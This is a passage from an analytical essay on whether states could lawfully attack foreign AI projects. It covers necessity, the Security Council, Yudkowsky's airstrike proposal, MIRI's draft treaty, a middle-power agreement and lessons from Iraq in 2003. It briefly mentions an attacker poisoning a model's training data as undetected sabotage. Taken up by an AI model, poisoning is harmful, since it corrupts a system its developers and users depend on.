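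The argument is even weaker if the danger is that developers might lose control of their system, because no state would be planning an attack. The attacker could instead plead necessity, which sometimes excuses an unlawful act that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn the oil that was polluting the coast, and no government protested. But the ship was in international waters and its crew had left. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would be a poor defence for a missile strike on a staffed building in China or Texas.

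Governments disagree on whether a hidden cyber intrusion is unlawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that France and the African Union hold that a state violates another's sovereignty by entering its networks without permission. Most Western governments also require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

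This vagueness gives American and British spies more freedom, but it would hurt both countries if somebody sabotaged their AI. If an attacker poisoned a model's training data, the victim might not be able to prove any harm for months. Kurosaki points out that allies could still impose sanctions under their own laws. For a stronger collective response, they would need a shared finding that the intrusion was illegal, and they wouldn't have one.

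### The Security Council

The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it decides that something threatens international peace, even if there has been no armed attack. It has interpreted such threats broadly, and in 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. It could probably decide the same about an AI project that had broken no law.

The Security Council can authorise an attack only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A member must abstain from some votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but not from votes on the use of force, so the United States or China could veto an attack on itself. Either could also veto an attack on a friendly state, such as the United Arab Emirates if it hosted an American company's data centre. The Council could most easily authorise attacks on weak states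 without powerful friends, which are among the states least likely to have a frontier AI project.

If a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can vote by a two-thirds majority to recommend collective action. It has claimed this power since 1950, but it cannot order any state to act, and most lawyers doubt that its recommendation would make an otherwise illegal attack legal. An attacker could still tell from the vote how isolated it was likely to be.

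When the Security Council authorises force, other countries can be very willing to help. In November 1990 it authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with China abstaining. More than 30 countries joined the US-led coalition, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's estimated $61 billion cost. But the United States would have had a good deal of support even without the authorisation, because Iraq had conquered a neighbour.

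### Plans to ban superintelligence and enforce the ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known call for enforcing a ban by force in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME. He proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

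Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional attacks, and that states should be prepared to make them even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He also acknowledged that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and offered Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent for acting against states that have not signed. It is a poor precedent, since the Security Council unanimously condemned that attack.

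Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would need permission for training above 10²² operations and could not go above 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025, so the leading developers had already exceeded the limit at least tenfold. The treaty would in effect forbid new training runs of a size that is now routine for these companies.

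An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

Article XII of the draft would let any single member with "credible evidence" use cyber operations or military force against a project aimed at superintelligence, without the Executive Council's permission. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly, avoid civilian harm where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but because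 it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have had the Council report to a conference of all the members.

Both of these plans require the strongest powers to take part. The researchers who described the "Vassal's Wager" have drafted an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. At current exchange rates, India and the European Union would together pass both thresholds. Members would agree on red lines and jointly punish each breach, first with export controls and sanctions and eventually with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous AI research as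 equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

| Plan | Who could decide to attack | Whom they could attack | What would come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | Not specified | Countries outside the agreement building large clusters | Agreements on a worldwide moratorium |
| MIRI's draft | Any member | Members, non-members and former members | Sanctions and a UN appeal, except in emergencies |
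| Middle-power agreement | Members, in extreme cases | Any state, including a superpower | Trade controls, sanctions, economic isolation |

India and the European Union would struggle to mount a military attack on Texas or inner China, and the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. The middle-power plan therefore depends on trade. The middle powers' claim to self-defence might matter more as a justification for sabotage, or for helping one superpower against the other.

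### What a treaty would change

If a treaty restricted AI development, a state that attacked an AI project could argue that the target had broken an international rule, which it cannot do now. If China had promised not to train large models and then trained them secretly, other members could accuse it of breaking a treaty it had signed. They could suspend some of their obligations to China in response, but the ban on using force would still apply.

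Joining the treaty might also count as consent to an attack on a member's territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the union's assembly has to make that decision, whereas MIRI's draft lets one member decide alone. Lawyers dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government under attack objects.

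Cyprus is a discouraging precedent for letting one state enforce a treaty. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the country's constitution, and their treaty allowed each to act alone if they could not act together. In July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, Turkey invaded and cited this right. The Security Council called for an end to foreign military intervention. In August a second Turkish offensive extended Turkey's control to more than a third of the island, and the Council formally disapproved. The US Congress cut off arms to Turkey, a NATO ally, from 1975 to 1978, a heavier American penalty than Israel suffered after Osirak, despite Turkey's treaty right. MIRI's draft bans permanent occupation, but other governments would still have to guess the attacker's intentions during the attack.

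A country that never signed the treaty would not be breaking it, because under the general law of treaties an agreement cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. The UN Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty, so a group of states cannot give themselves a right to attack outsiders where the Charter forbids it. Scher and colleagues try to fit their plan within Article 51 of the Charter by writing that the speed and scale of the danger may make pre-emptive self-defence necessary. The treaty's members could agree to interpret the law that way, but a country outside it, perhaps Brazil or Indonesia, would be free to disagree.

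The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, the June 2025 attacks on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they don't show that other states accept it as lawful. Their precedent for punishing a country that leaves the treaty is North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test but did not authorise an attack. Under MIRI's draft, a state would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

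Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or impose sanctions for it, which would remove many of the attacker's usual worries about its partners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, lists international legitimacy among the advantages of an agreed halt. It rates the risk of war as low under a halt and high where states rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour a halt. A treaty led by the United States and China might be more dangerous than no treaty if one of them left and the other felt entitled to attack.

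The invented numbers used earlier for a government deciding whether to endorse an attack suggest what authorisation could do. Without it, endorsement left the government 14 worse off than silence. Suppose a treaty cuts the penalty from voters and the target's friends from 12 to 3, and removes the cost of setting a precedent because outsiders cannot easily copy the procedure. With the attacker's favour still worth 5 and the risk of retaliation still costing 4, endorsement is worth

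5 − 3 − 4 = −2.

The government would still keep quiet, because the target could still retaliate. Helping with the attack changes more. If the penalty for helping falls from 20 to 5 and the precedent again costs nothing, helping is worth

100*p* + 10 − 5 − 25 = 100*p* − 20,

where *p* is how much the help raises the chance of success. The government would now help if it could raise that chance by more than 0.20, instead of 0.38. So a treaty might get the attacker more airfields and intelligence without getting it much more applause.

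A treaty might also make an attack less necessary. MIRI argues that an agreement could work before every country joined, if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But it would need Taiwan and the Netherlands as members, and both would come under pressure.

### What approval does to public opinion

Approval by an international body tends to raise public support for force, though the size of the increase varies widely. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) examines presidential approval during American military disputes between 1945 and 2001. The usual rise in the president's popularity was as much as nine percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the American action. The study covers real crises, so the Council may have supported actions that Americans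 would have favoured anyway.

Survey experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a story. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. International endorsement mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president and valued American participation in international institutions. These people seem to have used the endorsement as an outside check on a leader they did not trust.

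*Validating Threat* (Recchia and Chu, 2021) studied support for joining coalitions against weapons programmes, which are a closer parallel to an attack on AI. Approval by an international organisation raised support, largely because people took it as evidence that the threat was real. Such approval could be especially useful to someone attacking an AI project, since most people cannot judge whether a training run is dangerous.

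The value of approval as evidence depends on who gives it. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a project is truly dangerous. The attacker's own alliance would approve an attack with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not, since members like to please their protector. After its approval, the citizen should put the chance of danger at

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.35) ≈ 0.41.

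Now suppose a rival of the attacker also has to agree, so that approval has a probability of only 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.03 if it is not. The result is

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.021) ≈ 0.81.

A refusal by the second body would lower the citizen's estimate only slightly, to about 0.24, because rivals refuse so often anyway. On these invented figures, a joint statement by Washington and Beijing would persuade far more people than one by Washington and its allies.

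No known survey experiment has measured people's views on attacking an AI project. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to weapons that kill without human control. The answers do not show whether respondents would accept the bombing of a foreign data centre, or whether UN approval would change their minds. Results about nuclear programmes may not apply to AI projects either, because people associate nuclear weapons with mass death but associate AI partly with tools they use at work.

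### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of states attacking with disputed authority and on the basis of wrong intelligence. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously found Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm and gave it a final chance to comply, warning of "serious consequences". The American ambassador assured the Council that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war.

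The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for an invasion. They could not get the nine votes they needed, and France said it would use its veto. They withdrew the draft on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later. Britain argued that Iraq's breach had revived the permission to use force that the Council gave in 1990. Its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised the prime minister privately on 7 March that a second resolution would be the safest course. His public statement ten days later left out most of his doubts. Annan said in 2004 that the invasion was illegal under the Charter.

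In mid-March 2003, about three-quarters of British adults told the pollster MORI they would support British involvement in a war with Iraq if inspectors found proof of banned weapons and the UN Security Council voted for war. Only about a quarter would support it if neither happened. Because the question combined proof with a vote, it does not show how much the vote alone would have raised support. Once British troops were fighting, polls found that more than half the public supported the war, although inspectors had not found proof and the Council had not voted for it.

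Some governments acted on their objections. Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of the majority needed to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, and the United States had to redirect an army division. Germany opposed the war but let American forces use their bases in Germany and German airspace, and German soldiers guarded the bases. No government imposed sanctions on the United States. In May the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, and in October it authorised an international force in Iraq without endorsing the invasion.

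The attackers' evidence against Iraq turned out to be false. Colin Powell's claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on an informant known as "Curveball", who admitted in 2011 that he had lied. German intelligence did not let American officers question him directly before the war, so secrecy kept the United States from checking its own evidence.

The damage to trust lasted. In August 2013 the British government wanted to join American strikes on Syria over a chemical attack, and it published an intelligence assessment. The House of Commons voted against the government by 285 to 272, and several members cited Iraq, even though the intelligence that Syria had used chemical weapons was much better than the intelligence on Iraq had been.

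In Iraq, UN inspectors gave other countries a source of information besides the attackers. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles and wanted several more months. A treaty on AI could provide inspectors too, but under MIRI's draft the United States or China could each block a short-notice inspection, and both would receive all the data that the treaty's technical body collected. An attacker would have to identify its targets publicly but would not have to publish its evidence. Indonesia's government, for example, would often have to rely on what the United States and China told it, and would struggle to decide which to believe if they disagreed.
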